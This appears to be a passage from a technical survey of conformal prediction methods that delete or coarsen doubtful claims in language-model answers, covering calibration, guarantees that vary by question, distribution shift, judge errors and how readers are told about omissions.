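Subtracting gives 0.4C ≈ 105, so C is about 260 and F is about 10,820. The system coarsened only 2.2% of the claims. It kept about the same number of original claims as deletion did, so its advantage over deletion depends on the value of about 260 extra coarse statements.

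Most of them were good. Multiplying each policy's claims by its share with support gives about 245 more supported claims than deletion, and about 17 more unsupported ones. If a coarse claim is worth w and an unsupported one costs 1 point, the gain in utility is

(245w − 17) / 11,705.

This is positive whenever w is above roughly 0.07. It equals the reported 0.011 at w = 0.6 and only about 0.02 at w = 1, where a coarse claim is worth as much as the original. Coarsening therefore beats deletion here under almost any reasonable weight, but only slightly.

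A better scorer wouldn't change this. About 900 of the original claims lacked support. The system with perfect knowledge coarsened some 250 of them and omitted the other 650, nearly three quarters, because their only coarser version lacked support too. Perfect deletion would score 0.923, so perfect coarsening adds just 0.013. A longer sequence of versions, like the one Goren and colleagues use, might save more of these claims, but the later versions would be worth less.

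Poor thresholds can make coarsening worse than deletion. With the fixed thresholds, the system coarsened about 2,100 claims, most of them needlessly, and its utility of 0.852 was barely above that of the original answers. In a smaller test with 140 LongFact prompts, the system coarsened about 690 of 757 claims with the same thresholds. Calibrating the thresholds raised utility in that test from 0.584 to 0.929. In two tests on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, calibration raised utility from 0.596 to 0.862 with GPT-5.4 and from 0.708 to 0.930 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. These smaller tests did not include deletion, so they can't be used to compare it with coarsening.

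### When coarsening beats deletion

Suppose a claim is too doubtful to keep, and its coarser version is true with probability q. Deleting the claim scores 0. Coarsening it scores wq − (1 − q) on average, which is above 0 when

q > 1/(1 + w).

With w = 0.6, the coarser version has to be true at least 62.5% of the time. On LongFact, about 94% of the extra coarse claims had support, well above this level. The requirement rises if the penalty for a false claim is larger than the 1 point assumed here. With a penalty of 5 points, the coarser version has to be true more than about 89% of the time.

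The total gain also depends on how many claims are coarsened. On LongFact, each coarsened claim gained about 0.5 points on average, but only 2.2% of claims were coarsened, so the total gain was 0.011. If 20% of the claims had been doubtful and their coarser versions equally reliable, the gain would have been about 0.1. This fits the results of Goren and colleagues, whose open models made many more errors. In their tests, coarsening reduced the area by 10% to 26% compared with deletion.

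Coarsening is therefore most useful when an answer has many doubtful claims that are roughly right, such as a birth date with the wrong day but the right year. It adds little when the answer is already accurate or when the doubtful claims are wrong at every level of detail. If the target is for the whole answer to be correct, coarsening is also riskier than deletion at the same threshold, because each coarse claim it keeps could still be false. It may need a higher threshold to meet the target, so it loses some of the content it was meant to save.

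## Keeping more content under the same or an adjusted target

Cherian and colleagues show how much content a strict correctness target can remove, using GPT-3.5-Turbo's answer to a question about how often a shingles vaccine is required. The answer is that doctors usually recommend the vaccine from age 50, that it comes in two doses two to six months apart, that people currently need it once in their lifetime, and that they should consult a healthcare provider. With a target of 90%, ordinary deletion removes nearly all of this answer. With a target of 63%, the method Cherian and colleagues propose keeps almost all of it.

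The longer version in that comparison has both a better claim score and a lower target. Either change can keep more content, and so can tolerating a few false claims.

Deletion still removes a lot of text from newer models' answers. In *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, Rehman and Yeh (2026) had GPT-6 Luna search Wikipedia, decide whether to search again, and then answer. With a 95% target, deletion kept 43% of the model's claims on TriviaQA, 24% on HotpotQA and 11% on Natural Questions, where 83% of the answers were left empty. Each calibration set had only 30 questions, so a single high-scoring unsupported claim set the threshold. With larger sets, deletion would probably have kept more claims.

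### Learning a better claim score

Cherian and colleagues combine four scores into a weighted sum: the frequency score, stated confidence, order of appearance, and the probability that the model assigns to "T" when asked whether a claim is true. They choose the weights that keep the most claims after calibration. This goal differs from predicting truth as accurately as possible, because the weights also change the threshold.

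Suppose the score is frequency alone, and the false claim that sets the threshold appeared in all five re-sampled answers. The threshold is then 1, and a true claim with a frequency of 0.8 is lost. If the model's stated confidence is 0.4 for the false claim and 0.9 for the true one, averaging the two scores lowers the threshold to 0.7 and gives the true claim 0.85, so it survives. (This assumes that no other false claim becomes the new obstacle.)

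They find good weights with a method they call conditional boosting. They repeatedly split some training data in two, compute the threshold on one part, count the surviving claims on the other, and adjust the weights to raise that count. Since a claim either survives or doesn't, the count changes in jumps, so during training they replace the yes/no rule with a smooth curve. Afterwards they hold the weights fixed and calibrate as usual on separate data, which preserves the guarantee.

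They tested it on MedLFQA, which combines four collections of health questions, using 1,421 questions for learning, 2,354 for calibration and 500 for testing. At a 90% target, the learned score kept 39% of the claims on average, a large improvement over the 24% kept by the frequency score. Part of the remaining loss may come from the labels. GPT-3.5-Turbo judged each claim against a single reference answer, often written by another language model, so a true claim that the reference didn't mention counted as false.

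Hittesdorf and colleagues extended the idea to reasoning steps that depend on one another. During training, they also used a smooth version of the rule that a step is kept only if all the steps it depends on are kept, and they used the exact rule for testing. Their learned score kept up to 141% more claims than the frequency score on MATH and up to 61% more on FELM. The MATH figure is high partly because the frequency score kept so few claims there, fewer than one per solution at the strictest target reported earlier.

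#### Scoring the answer as a whole

In *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026) change the threshold so that it applies to a running product of the claims' probabilities. Three large language models estimate the probability that each claim is true, and a weighted average combines their estimates. The procedure sorts the claims from most to least probable, multiplies their probabilities in that order, and stops when the product falls below the threshold.

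If four claims have probabilities of 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, the running products are 0.99, 0.94, 0.85 and 0.51, and a threshold of 0.8 keeps the first three claims. Unlike a threshold on single claims, the product accounts for the answer's length. With 20 claims at 0.98 each, a single-claim threshold of 0.95 would keep them all, though the chance that all 20 are true is only 67% if they are independent. A threshold of 0.8 on the product would keep 11. Calibration still sets the threshold, so the guarantee does not depend on independence or on accurate probabilities.

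The method also calibrates each group of questions separately. This table shows the share of claims kept at a 90% target, with the measured correctness in brackets:

| Questions | Single threshold | Cherian and colleagues | Noh and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MedLFQA | 2% (90%) | 31% (90%) | 50% (90%) |
| WikiBio (biographies) | 1% (90%) | 11% (89%) | 25% (90%) |
| ExpertQA | 13% (91%) | 17% (85%) | 15% (90%) |

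The gain is substantial on the first two datasets. Much of it probably comes from the three large models, since the method of Cherian and colleagues had to rely on re-sampled answers. Noh and colleagues prove that as probability estimates improve, retention approaches the level a perfect estimate would give. In their tests, the combined score kept more claims than one model's score. It was also faster, taking about 600 seconds for 500 biographies, compared with 1,640.

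Retention figures from different papers are hard to compare, even on the same benchmark, because the baselines vary a lot. At the same target, the single-threshold method keeps 2% of MedLFQA claims here, while the frequency score kept 24% in Cherian and colleagues' test.

### Thresholds that depend on the question

Cherian and colleagues measured how unevenly a single threshold works across kinds of question. They had GPT-3.5-Turbo write 8,516 biographies of people sampled from Wikipedia and sorted them by how often each person's article was viewed in January 2023. With one threshold for everyone, correctness varied with popularity and was lowest for obscure people. Noh and colleagues found the same pattern at an 80% target, where a single threshold gave 74% correctness for the least-viewed people and 85% for the most-viewed.

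The remedy is to let the threshold vary with page views, using quantile regression. Ordinary regression fits a curve through the middle of the data, whereas quantile regression fits one that a chosen share of the data lies below. Let r be a calibration answer's minimum safe threshold and g the threshold that the curve assigns to it. The penalty for a poor fit is

(1 − α)(r − g) if g is too low, and α(g − r) if g is too high.

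At α = 0.1, the penalty for a threshold that is too low is nine times the penalty for one that is too high by the same amount. If g must be the same number for every question, the total penalty is smallest when 90% of the values of r lie below it, which gives the familiar single threshold. Cherian and colleagues instead let g be a cubic curve in the number of page views. Because r is unknown for the new question, the procedure tries possible values, refits the curve with each one included, and takes the highest value that doesn't exceed the threshold fitted with it. This plays the same role as the "+ 1" in the ordinary rule.

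With a small random adjustment, the result satisfies

E[f(X) · (C − (1 − α))] = 0

for every function f in the family used for the curve. X stands for the features of the question and answer, and C is 1 if the backed-off answer is correct and 0 if not. Setting f = 1 gives the usual guarantee on the average. If the family includes a function that equals 1 for one group and 0 for everyone else, correctness within that group is also exactly 1 − α. Kiyani, Pappas and Hassani (2024), in *Length Optimization in Conformal Prediction*, describe both guarantees as special cases of this condition. Allowing every possible f would give a guarantee for each individual question, but no method can achieve that from limited data without returning useless answers.

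In the biography test, correctness stayed close to the target at every level of popularity. The method kept more claims about well-known people and fewer about obscure ones. The theorem does not strictly cover the popularity groups in the results because the family contained only cubic curves, though the curve fitted the groups well. Giving each group its own threshold would extend the guarantee to every group, but each would need enough data. The least-viewed group made up 1.5% of the biographies, or about 88 of the 5,890 in a calibration set. At a 90% target, the group's actual correctness would vary between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points.

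#### Without predefined groups

A developer may not know which groups matter. Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, train a small neural network to predict a suitable threshold from the wording of the request. They divide each claim's score by this prediction and calibrate one threshold for the rescaled scores. The test covered eight categories with 300 answers each. This table gives correctness in five of them at an 80% target:

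| Category | Mistral 7B, single threshold | Mistral 7B, adaptive | Gemma 3 12B, single threshold | Gemma 3 12B, adaptive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inventions | 85.6% | 81.0% | 86.1% | 80.1% |
| Movies | 83.6% | 79.1% | 87.7% | 80.0% |
| Biographies | 81.4% | 79.5% | 75.4% | 79.8% |
| Landmarks | 73.3% | 79.0% | 79.8% | 79.3% |
| Artworks | 75.5% | 81.1% | 65.1% | 81.2% |

The formal guarantee still covers only the average, and results for a single category varied more between random splits than they did with one threshold. But the gaps between categories nearly disappeared, and the total amount deleted barely changed. For Gemma, the procedure deleted more claims about artworks and fewer about inventions.

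Although correctness was more even, both methods still deleted 81% to 82% of the true claims at a target of only 80%. Learned scores don't always improve retention. Cherian and colleagues' boosted method did no better here. It exceeded the target in every category, and for Gemma it deleted 85% to 93% of the claims, compared with 79% to 89% for the adaptive method.

Requiring equal correctness across groups can also conflict with keeping as much text as possible. Kiyani and colleagues keep the score fixed and choose the threshold function that makes prediction sets smallest. In their example, the smallest sets that meet an average target have different error rates for different groups. Applied to deletion, the same approach would allow more errors where avoiding them requires deleting the most text, which in a set of biographies probably means those of obscure people. A group guarantee prevents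 this by limiting the error rate in each group.

### Letting the promised probability vary

Cherian and colleagues' other main proposal is to choose a different correctness target for each question and report it with the answer. They write the allowed error as α(X), so the promised probability of correctness is 1 − α(X). In the medical experiment, they wanted to keep at least 70% of the claims.

They first learn how much error they must allow for each kind of question. On training data, they run deletion with many values of α and record the lowest value at which at least 70% of the claims survive, both there and at every higher value. A second quantile regression then predicts a level, α(X), that should be high enough for about 85% of similar questions. They restrict α(X) to between 0.1 and 0.5, so the promised probability stays between 50% and 90%. They then calibrate on new data as before,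 with α(X) in place of α in the penalty.

Their Theorem 3.2 gives the corresponding guarantee:

E[f(X) · (C − (1 − α(X)))] = 0.

The promises are meaningful only if the family of functions includes indicators for ranges of the promise, such as 70% to 75%. The share of correct answers within each range then equals the average promise in that range. Cherian and colleagues compare this with a weather forecaster, whose 70% forecasts are calibrated if it rains on 70% of those days. Without these indicators, the promises only have to match the share of correct answers on average. In one of their simulations without them, the promised levels had no relation to actual correctness.

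On MedLFQA, the promised correctness levels ranged from about 50% to 85% and closely matched measured correctness. Most answers kept at least 70% of their claims, though the theorem doesn't guarantee that share. Boosting again allowed higher promised levels with the same share of claims kept.

#### Choosing the level afterwards

Choosing an error level after seeing the scored claims, in order to keep enough of them, breaks the ordinary guarantee, as Dhillon, Pandeva and colleagues (2025) explain in *E-Scores for (In)Correctness Assessment of Generative Model Outputs*. The guarantee holds only for a level chosen without looking at the scores. If a user allows a 10% error rate and then notices that the same text would have survived at 1%, the guarantee does not justify claiming 99% confidence. Cherian and colleagues avoid the problem by fixing the function α(X) on separate data before calibration.

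Dhillon and colleagues offer scores that do allow a later choice, including a rule that keeps a fixed fraction of the candidate answers. If A is the level the user ends up with, their guarantee is

E[(1 if the answer contains an error, otherwise 0) / A] ≤ 1.

An error at A = 0.01 counts as 100 and an error at A = 0.5 counts as 2, so errors count more when the user claimed high confidence. The condition reduces to the usual guarantee when A is fixed, but it is weaker than calibration when A varies. For example, if half the answers have A = 0.1 and half have A = 0.5, the condition allows a 20% error rate in the first half if the second half has no errors. Answers with a stated confidence of 90% could then be correct only 80% of the time. *Backward Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses the same condition for ordinary prediction sets, where the user fixes the size of the set and the data determine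 the error level.

### Tolerating a few false claims

In the biographies, even a variable promise was too weak to be useful, because it rarely exceeded 50% when Cherian and colleagues required zero false claims and aimed to keep 80% of the text. They therefore set the limit of three false claims mentioned earlier.

A small change to calibration sets an answer's minimum safe threshold at the score of its fourth-highest-scoring false claim instead of its highest-scoring one. If the false claims score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, the minimum drops from 0.9 to 0.4, which keeps every true claim that scores between those values. It also keeps the three highest-scoring false claims, which are the ones the model is most confident about.

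*IntroConformal* (2026) applies the other loose target mentioned earlier, a limit on the average share of false claims, to descriptions of images.

### What a 55% promise is worth

If medical answers carry a 55% correctness guarantee, on average 45 in 100 contain at least one claim that the judge would reject. The individual claims may still be fairly reliable. If an answer has ten independent claims, each needs only about a 94% chance of being true for there to be a 55% chance that all ten are true. But the reader doesn't know which claim is doubtful, and one wrong dose could matter more than nine correct background facts.

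Noh and colleagues consider variable error rates unsuitable for medicine and law, where users need a fixed guarantee. In one test on biographies, they set Cherian and colleagues' method to retain the same share of claims as their own. It kept 26% of the claims with 72% correctness, while theirs kept 28% with 90% correctness. This result shows the value of better scores more than it shows a problem with variable guarantees, since users accurately told to expect 72% would not have been misled. A stronger objection is that the guaranteed level depends on how much text the developer wants to keep, so the guarantee is weakest where the model is least reliable, regardless of how much harm an error might do.

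A fixed target can mislead too, since empty answers count as correct. Without deletion, 65% of GPT-6 Luna's answers to the Natural Questions sample had full support. Out of 100 questions, the figures from Rehman and Yeh imply roughly the following:

| | Fully supported | At least one unsupported claim | Empty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No deletion | 65 | 35 | 0 |
| Deletion with a 95% target | 15 | 2 | 83 |

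The second row is better for someone who will act on the answers without checking them, but someone who can check them may well prefer the first row, accurately labeled as 65% correct. The non-empty answers in the second row are correct about 89% of the time, not 95%.

Varying the promised probability of correctness is therefore more candid than fixing it, if the probability is calibrated and shown to the reader. It is a weaker safety rule, though, because it lets more errors through. For medical answers, a sensible compromise would be to set a minimum probability according to the harm an error could cause, and to abstain when an answer cannot meet it. Cherian and colleagues chose their 50% floor for interpretability and numerical stability, not to limit harm, but they mention that a developer could set stricter levels for high-stakes questions.

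### Guaranteeing content instead of correctness

All these methods guarantee something about errors and then try to keep as much text as they can. Kuwahara, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees*, instead guarantee that a summary keeps the important sentences and then try to make it short. Their summaries are made of sentences copied from a longer document.

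Each calibration document comes with a list of its important sentences. Let B be the share of them that the summary keeps. The user chooses a minimum share β and an allowed failure rate α, and the guarantee is

P(B ≥ β) ≥ 1 − α.

A model scores every sentence for importance. For each calibration document, the procedure finds the highest threshold that still keeps at least a share β of the important sentences. It then uses the ⌊α(n + 1)⌋-th lowest of these thresholds. With n = 100 calibration documents and α = 0.2, this is the 20th lowest, so about 80% of documents keep at least a share β of their important sentences. Returning the full document always meets this target, just as an empty answer always meets a correctness target.

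Keeping more of the important content leaves a longer text. Kuwahara and colleagues asked for an 80% chance of keeping at least 80% of the important sentences, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the scorer. In transcripts of company earnings calls, the method could remove only 37% of the text, although 10% of the sentences were important. In customer-service conversations, where 27% of the sentences were important, it removed 49%.

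Rewriting the selected sentences as smoother prose removes the guarantee. On earnings calls, selecting sentences and then rewriting them still came much closer to the 80% target than asking GPT-4o mini to summarize the calls directly while keeping a stated share of the important content. The direct summaries kept that share only 55% to 70% of the time and were about the same length.

A similar guarantee for a chatbot's answer would be harder to provide, because copied sentences are at least faithful to their source, while the important claims in an answer may be false. Removing false claims can also require a higher threshold than keeping the important true ones allows. If a false claim scores 0.9 and a vital true one scores 0.7, any threshold that removes the first also removes the second. Satisfying both guarantees then requires a better score or a different answer. Emmenegger and colleagues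 change the answer. They argue that deleting claims often leaves answers incomplete or unhelpful, so they calibrate how the model samples its answer to steer it toward responses in a high-confidence region.

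## What the correctness guarantee does not cover

A calibrated procedure can meet its correctness target and still return almost nothing. It can also miss the target when the answers it filters differ from the ones used to calibrate it. Chen and colleagues found both problems when they tested deletion in systems that give the model source documents. Both findings are consistent with the theorem, which does not limit how much is deleted and applies only when new cases are exchangeable with the calibration cases.

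### Strict targets and empty answers

The tests covered biographies of 601 people, about 1,000 competition math problems and 1,000 search queries from Natural Questions. The 13 open models came from the Qwen3, Llama 3, SmolLM2 and gpt-oss families and ranged from 135 million to 117 billion parameters. Each biography request came with the person's Wikipedia page, and each query with a passage containing the answer. The math problems had no documents, so GPT-5 nano wrote the definitions and theorems each one required. Chen and colleagues assumed perfect retrieval, so their results exclude the errors a real system makes when it fetches the wrong page.

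The documents helped a great deal before any deletion. Given the right Wikipedia page, the small model Qwen3-4B wrote adequate biographies of little-known people about as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 did.

Deletion then removed much of this content at strict targets. With every scoring method, few of the true claims remained and many answers ended up empty. Showing the document to the scorer as well as the writer saved more true claims and left fewer answers empty, especially at the strictest targets, but didn't solve the problem.

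Content loss can rise suddenly as the target gets stricter. Suppose 8% of the calibration answers contain a false claim with the highest possible score. A 90% target allows for those errors, but a 95% target requires a threshold above the highest score, which removes all content from every answer while still satisfying the guarantee.

At a 95% target, Chen and colleagues measured sufficient correctness for all questions and for only those whose original answer was sufficient. The second, conditional figure was higher, which they take as a sign that many failures came from the original answer rather than from deletion. But by their formula the conditional figure can never be lower than the overall one, so only the size of the gap is informative. The gap was larger for math problems and search queries than for biographies, probably because more of the original math and search answers were insufficient.

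### Small entailment models as scorers

A better score would reduce these losses, and a small model can sometimes produce one. Chen and colleagues tried DeBERTa, a model with 184 million parameters trained to judge whether a document entails a statement. On biographies, its scores matched or beat the confidence ratings of much larger language models. On math problems, however, the larger models' ratings kept more true claims and left fewer answers empty.

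They say the method reduces computation more than a hundredfold. But their own estimates for processing 2,000 tokens (pieces of text) are 4.9 × 10¹¹ operations for DeBERTa and 1.44 × 10¹³ for gpt-oss-20b, a factor of about 29. The larger figure is plausible if the language model rates each claim five times, as in several of their experiments, which raises the factor to about 147.

Larger language models were not reliably better scorers. Scoring improved with size in the Llama family, but Qwen3-0.6B did as well as the 32-billion-parameter version, and gpt-oss-120b did not consistently beat gpt-oss-20b. Numerical ratings worked better than yes/no answers, and averaging several ratings helped. Asking the model to reason step by step or quote its evidence did not reliably help.

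These results make sense when a document is available, because the scorer only has to compare two texts. When a chatbot answers from memory, an entailment model can't help in this way because there is no document to compare the answer with.

### Calibrating on another model's answers

To test what happens without exchangeability, Chen and colleagues calibrated the procedure once on 50 answers from the open model they were testing and once on the 50 GPT-4 answers that Mohri and Hashimoto had labeled by hand. With the GPT-4 answers, correctness could fall below the target, especially when the target was high. For Qwen3-4B, the drop was largest on math problems.

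Some entailment scorers still met the target when Qwen3-4B wrote the answers, but they kept far fewer true claims. They did worse with answers from Llama-3.2-3B, so a scorer that works after one change of model may fail after another.

A simple formula shows how the target can fail. Let F_cal(t) be the share of answers like the calibration ones whose minimum safe threshold is at most t, and let F_new(t) be the same share for the new answers. Calibration picks a threshold q where F_cal(q) is about 1 − α. The correctness of the new answers is F_new(q), so the shortfall is about

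F_cal(q) − F_new(q).

Suppose a threshold of 0.8 is high enough for 90% of GPT-4's answers but only 75% of another model's. A developer who calibrates on GPT-4 with a 90% target and then applies the threshold to the other model gets 75% correctness. If 0.8 is instead high enough for 97% of the other model's answers, correctness is 97% and the procedure deletes more than it needs to. The procedure cannot detect either problem because it has no references for the new questions.

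The drop could come partly from the new judge or the new kind of evidence, because the experiment changed both of these as well as the model. GPT-4 had written its answers without the documents, and Mohri and Hashimoto had checked them with Google. GPT-5 nano judged the new answers against a single document. The test is still realistic, because a developer who reuses a public calibration set would face the same combination of changes.

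#### Changing only the settings

The guarantee may not hold if a model's settings change after calibration, even if the model itself stays the same. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, changed only the sampling temperature and the numerical precision of the model's weights. They tested eight small models on multiple-choice and classification tasks, where conformal prediction returns a set of labels. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, the sets contained the right answer 90.2% of the time when the calibration settings matched those in use. When the settings differed, the average fell to 63.9%, and the lowest figure was 50.8%.

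Lowering the temperature makes the model's probabilities more extreme. When the model is wrong, the right answer then gets a smaller probability and can fall below a cut-off chosen at a higher temperature. Raising the temperature can make the sets larger than necessary. Doula and Mühlhäuser didn't test claim deletion, but the frequency score would probably have a similar weakness. At a lower temperature, the re-sampled answers would repeat the same false claims more often, which would raise those claims' scores.

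Developers who use a model through an online service may not control these settings, or know when they change. *IntroConformal* recommends recalibrating after any fine-tuning or model version change. It also warns that someone could design an input to raise the model's confidence in a false claim, which would void the guarantee.

### Inserting plausible falsehoods

In another test, Chen and colleagues left the calibration answers unchanged but replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in each new answer with false ones. GPT-5 nano wrote each replacement, then judged whether a language model might plausibly make it up. If not, it wrote another.

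As the share of falsehoods rose, correctness fell sharply for all three models that wrote and scored the answers. On math problems, the drop was steep even when the share was 10%, since changing one number can turn a correct step into a convincing error. Setting a very high correctness target recovered some of the lost correctness, but only by deleting most of the true claims too.

Whole-answer correctness is especially fragile here. Suppose an answer has 20 claims and the procedure removes each inserted falsehood with probability 0.9, independently of the others.

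| Claims replaced | Falsehoods in the answer | Chance of removing all of them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 2 | 81% |
| 25% | 5 | 59% |
| 50% | 10 | 35% |

This is a stress test rather than a forecast, because few systems would suddenly start getting half of their previously correct claims wrong. Still, even with access to the document, the scorers missed many of the replacements, although each one was supposed to contradict the document or lack support in it.

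Chen and colleagues then replaced claims with falsehoods in the calibration answers as well. With 25% of the claims replaced in the new answers, replacing 10% in the calibration answers left correctness far below the target. Replacing 25% made the two sets alike again and brought correctness back to the target, as the theorem implies. Replacing 50% of the calibration claims made the procedure more cautious than necessary.

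Meeting the target again left many more answers empty, particularly on math problems. The scorers still couldn't separate the falsehoods from the true claims, so the threshold had to rise until it removed both. A developer would also have to guess the share of falsehoods in advance, and the guarantee would not hold if the guess were too low.

### Replies to changing conditions

The most direct fix is to recalibrate with the same model, settings, scorer and kind of question that the system will use. This restores the guarantee, but someone has to label new answers whenever any of these changes. If each answer contains 20 claims, the 1,000 calibration cases that Angelopoulos and Bates recommend would require 20,000 judgments.

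Some changes may do little harm, as Goren and colleagues found when they applied thresholds from LongFact to biographies. Only the questions changed in that test, while the models, prompts and judge stayed the same. The target was also the share of false claims, which is less demanding than requiring the whole answer to be correct. The result is therefore compatible with the larger failures in Chen and colleagues' tests, and it doesn't show that a threshold from one model can safely be used with another.

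If only the mix of questions has changed, a developer can give more weight to the calibration questions that resemble the new one. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, do this according to how close each calibration question is to the new prompt. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, their method came closer to the target than ordinary conformal prediction did. Applied to deletion, it would choose the lowest threshold q for which

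(total weight of calibration questions with r ≤ q) / (total weight of all questions, including the new one) ≥ 1 − α.

Weighting the calibration questions uses the data less efficiently. If 20 of 100 questions get a weight of 1 and the others get 0.1, the set is about as informative as 38 equally weighted questions. Weighting also can't correct for a change of model. If Qwen makes errors on questions that GPT-4 answers correctly, giving those questions more weight doesn't reveal Qwen's errors.

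Doula and Mühlhäuser handle changes in settings more cautiously. They calibrate a threshold for each setting and use the highest, which meets the target in any of those settings. The same method would work for deletion, because raising the threshold can't make a correct answer incorrect. But the setting that needs the most deletion would determine how much content every answer loses, and the guarantee would not cover untested settings.

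#### Requiring a minimum number of answers

Protecting correctness by returning more empty answers may leave a system with little use. *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) calls a guarantee "vacuously safe" if a system can meet it by declining nearly every question. The paper's procedure is designed for systems that either answer a question or decline it. It issues a certificate only if the data support both that at most a share α of the returned answers are wrong and that the system answers at least a share β of the questions.

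This approach allows the mix of questions to change but assumes that the chance of an error on any particular question stays the same. Labeled examples from the old source help establish the error rate, and unlabeled questions from the new source help establish how many the system will answer. The amount of data needed depends on the slack, which is the gap between the share of questions the system must answer and the largest share it can answer within the error limit. Halving the slack takes about four times as many examples.

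Having to estimate how the questions have changed also sharply reduces the number of certificates issued. In 1,024 simulated cases, the procedure issued 583 certificates when given the exact change and only eight when it had to estimate the change. None of these certificates was wrong. In a test that moved from questions about Wikipedia articles to questions about news stories, the procedure did not certify the system. A later analysis suggested that more data wouldn't have helped, because the system couldn't answer the required share of questions within the error limit. Withholding a certificate is still more informative than reporting 95% correctness that comes mostly from empty answers.

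### Errors by the judge

Recalibration restores the guarantee only relative to the labels. If η is the probability that a returned answer contains an error that the judge would miss, then

P(the answer is really correct) ≥ 1 − α − η.

A 90% target with η = 5% therefore ensures only 85% real correctness. Three of the 2026 papers compare their automated judge with people:

| Paper | Judge | Claims checked | Agreement with people |
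| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-5 nano | 200 from biographies | 76.5% and 77.0% |
| Goren and colleagues | gpt-oss-120b with Wikipedia search | 500 at various levels of detail | About 91% |
| *IntroConformal* | GPT-5.4 | 372 about images | 86.0% |

These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the claims differ in difficulty and people make errors too. If the two students in Chen and colleagues' test were equally accurate and all errors were independent, their 73% agreement with each other would mean each was right about 84% of the time, and GPT-5 nano about 89%. If the judges share some mistakes, their accuracy could be lower than these estimates.

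Even if GPT-5 nano labels 89% of claims correctly, it would label every claim in a 20-claim answer correctly only about one time in ten, assuming independent errors. Some of the empty answers in these experiments may therefore be empty because the judge wrongly rejected true claims.

#### Random errors mostly cost content

*IntroConformal* tests this by randomly reversing some of the calibration labels for descriptions of images. The method aims to keep the average share of false claims below 10%, and an empty answer counts as having no false claims.

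| Labels reversed | Average share of false claims | Empty answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 5.4% | 25.0% |
| 5% | 1.2% | 53.5% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 67.8% |
| 15% | Below 0.1% | 77.1% |

Most high-scoring claims are true, so randomly reversing calibration labels mainly marks true claims as false, and calibration then raises the threshold. *SCOPE* (2026) reports the same pattern for language models that choose the better of two responses and abstain when unsure. Even with 20% of the calibration labels reversed, the error rate stayed below its 10% limit, but in many of the tests the method accepted almost no cases.

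A whole-answer target is probably even more sensitive to the judge's errors. If a judge wrongly rejects 5% of true claims at random, it will reject at least one claim in 64% of answers that contain 20 true claims. Each of those answers then appears to need a higher threshold than it does.

#### Shared errors can break the target

Judges make systematic mistakes. A model may repeat a common misconception in every re-sampled answer, and a judge trained on similar text may accept it. The false claim then gets a high score and a "true" label, so calibration doesn't help remove it. *IntroConformal* acknowledges that such bias could make the threshold too low.

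Shared errors are more likely when one model does several jobs. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5 nano split the answers into claims, judged them, and wrote both the inserted falsehoods and the reference material for the math problems. The comparison with human judges covered its verdicts on biographies but not on mathematics.

Judge errors also limit how precisely a very accurate system can be measured. Figures reported by Goren and colleagues imply that their judge accepted about 9% of the unsupported claims and rejected about 10% of the supported ones. At those rates, a text with 5% unsupported claims would appear to have about 14%. The two kinds of error roughly cancel when half the claims are unsupported, as in their test sample. Error rates may well be lower on easier text, but small measured differences between accurate systems may still be unreliable.

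### What the reader doesn't know

Even if the judge makes no errors and the new questions match the calibration set, a reader can still misunderstand a correct answer, because nothing in it marks the missing detail. When Chen and colleagues have a model merge the surviving claims, they tell it to use only those claims but don't ask it to mention that anything is missing. If no claims survive, it returns empty text with no explanation.

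A less specific answer can be correct and still give a false impression. A reader told that George Cukor was born in "the 1890s" may conclude that historians don't know the exact date, when the answer is vague only because the model had low confidence in a more specific one.

Goren and colleagues warn against treating the less specific answers as independently verified. For high-stakes uses, they recommend checking sources, involving human experts and telling readers when the procedure has made an answer less specific. Their prompt for rebuilding answers doesn't add such a notice, although the procedure has a record of every claim it changed.

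It is hard to write a useful notice that details have been removed. A general warning on every answer wouldn't show which details are missing, while a separate note for each deletion could overwhelm a biography that has lost 25 claims. A specific note could also convey the false information that the procedure was meant to remove. For example, gpt-oss-20b's original biography of Cukor wrongly credits him with an Oscar for the screenplay of *The Philadelphia Story*. A note that "details of his screenplay Oscar have been omitted" would imply that he won one. "Some details about his awards have been omitted because the model was unsure" avoids this problem and still lets the reader know what to look up.

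The usefulness test by Goren and colleagues doesn't settle whether readers need these notices. Its judges saw both answers side by side, so they could notice what was missing, but an ordinary reader sees only the less specific one. A better test would show each person one version, with or without a notice, and then ask what they believe about the missing details.
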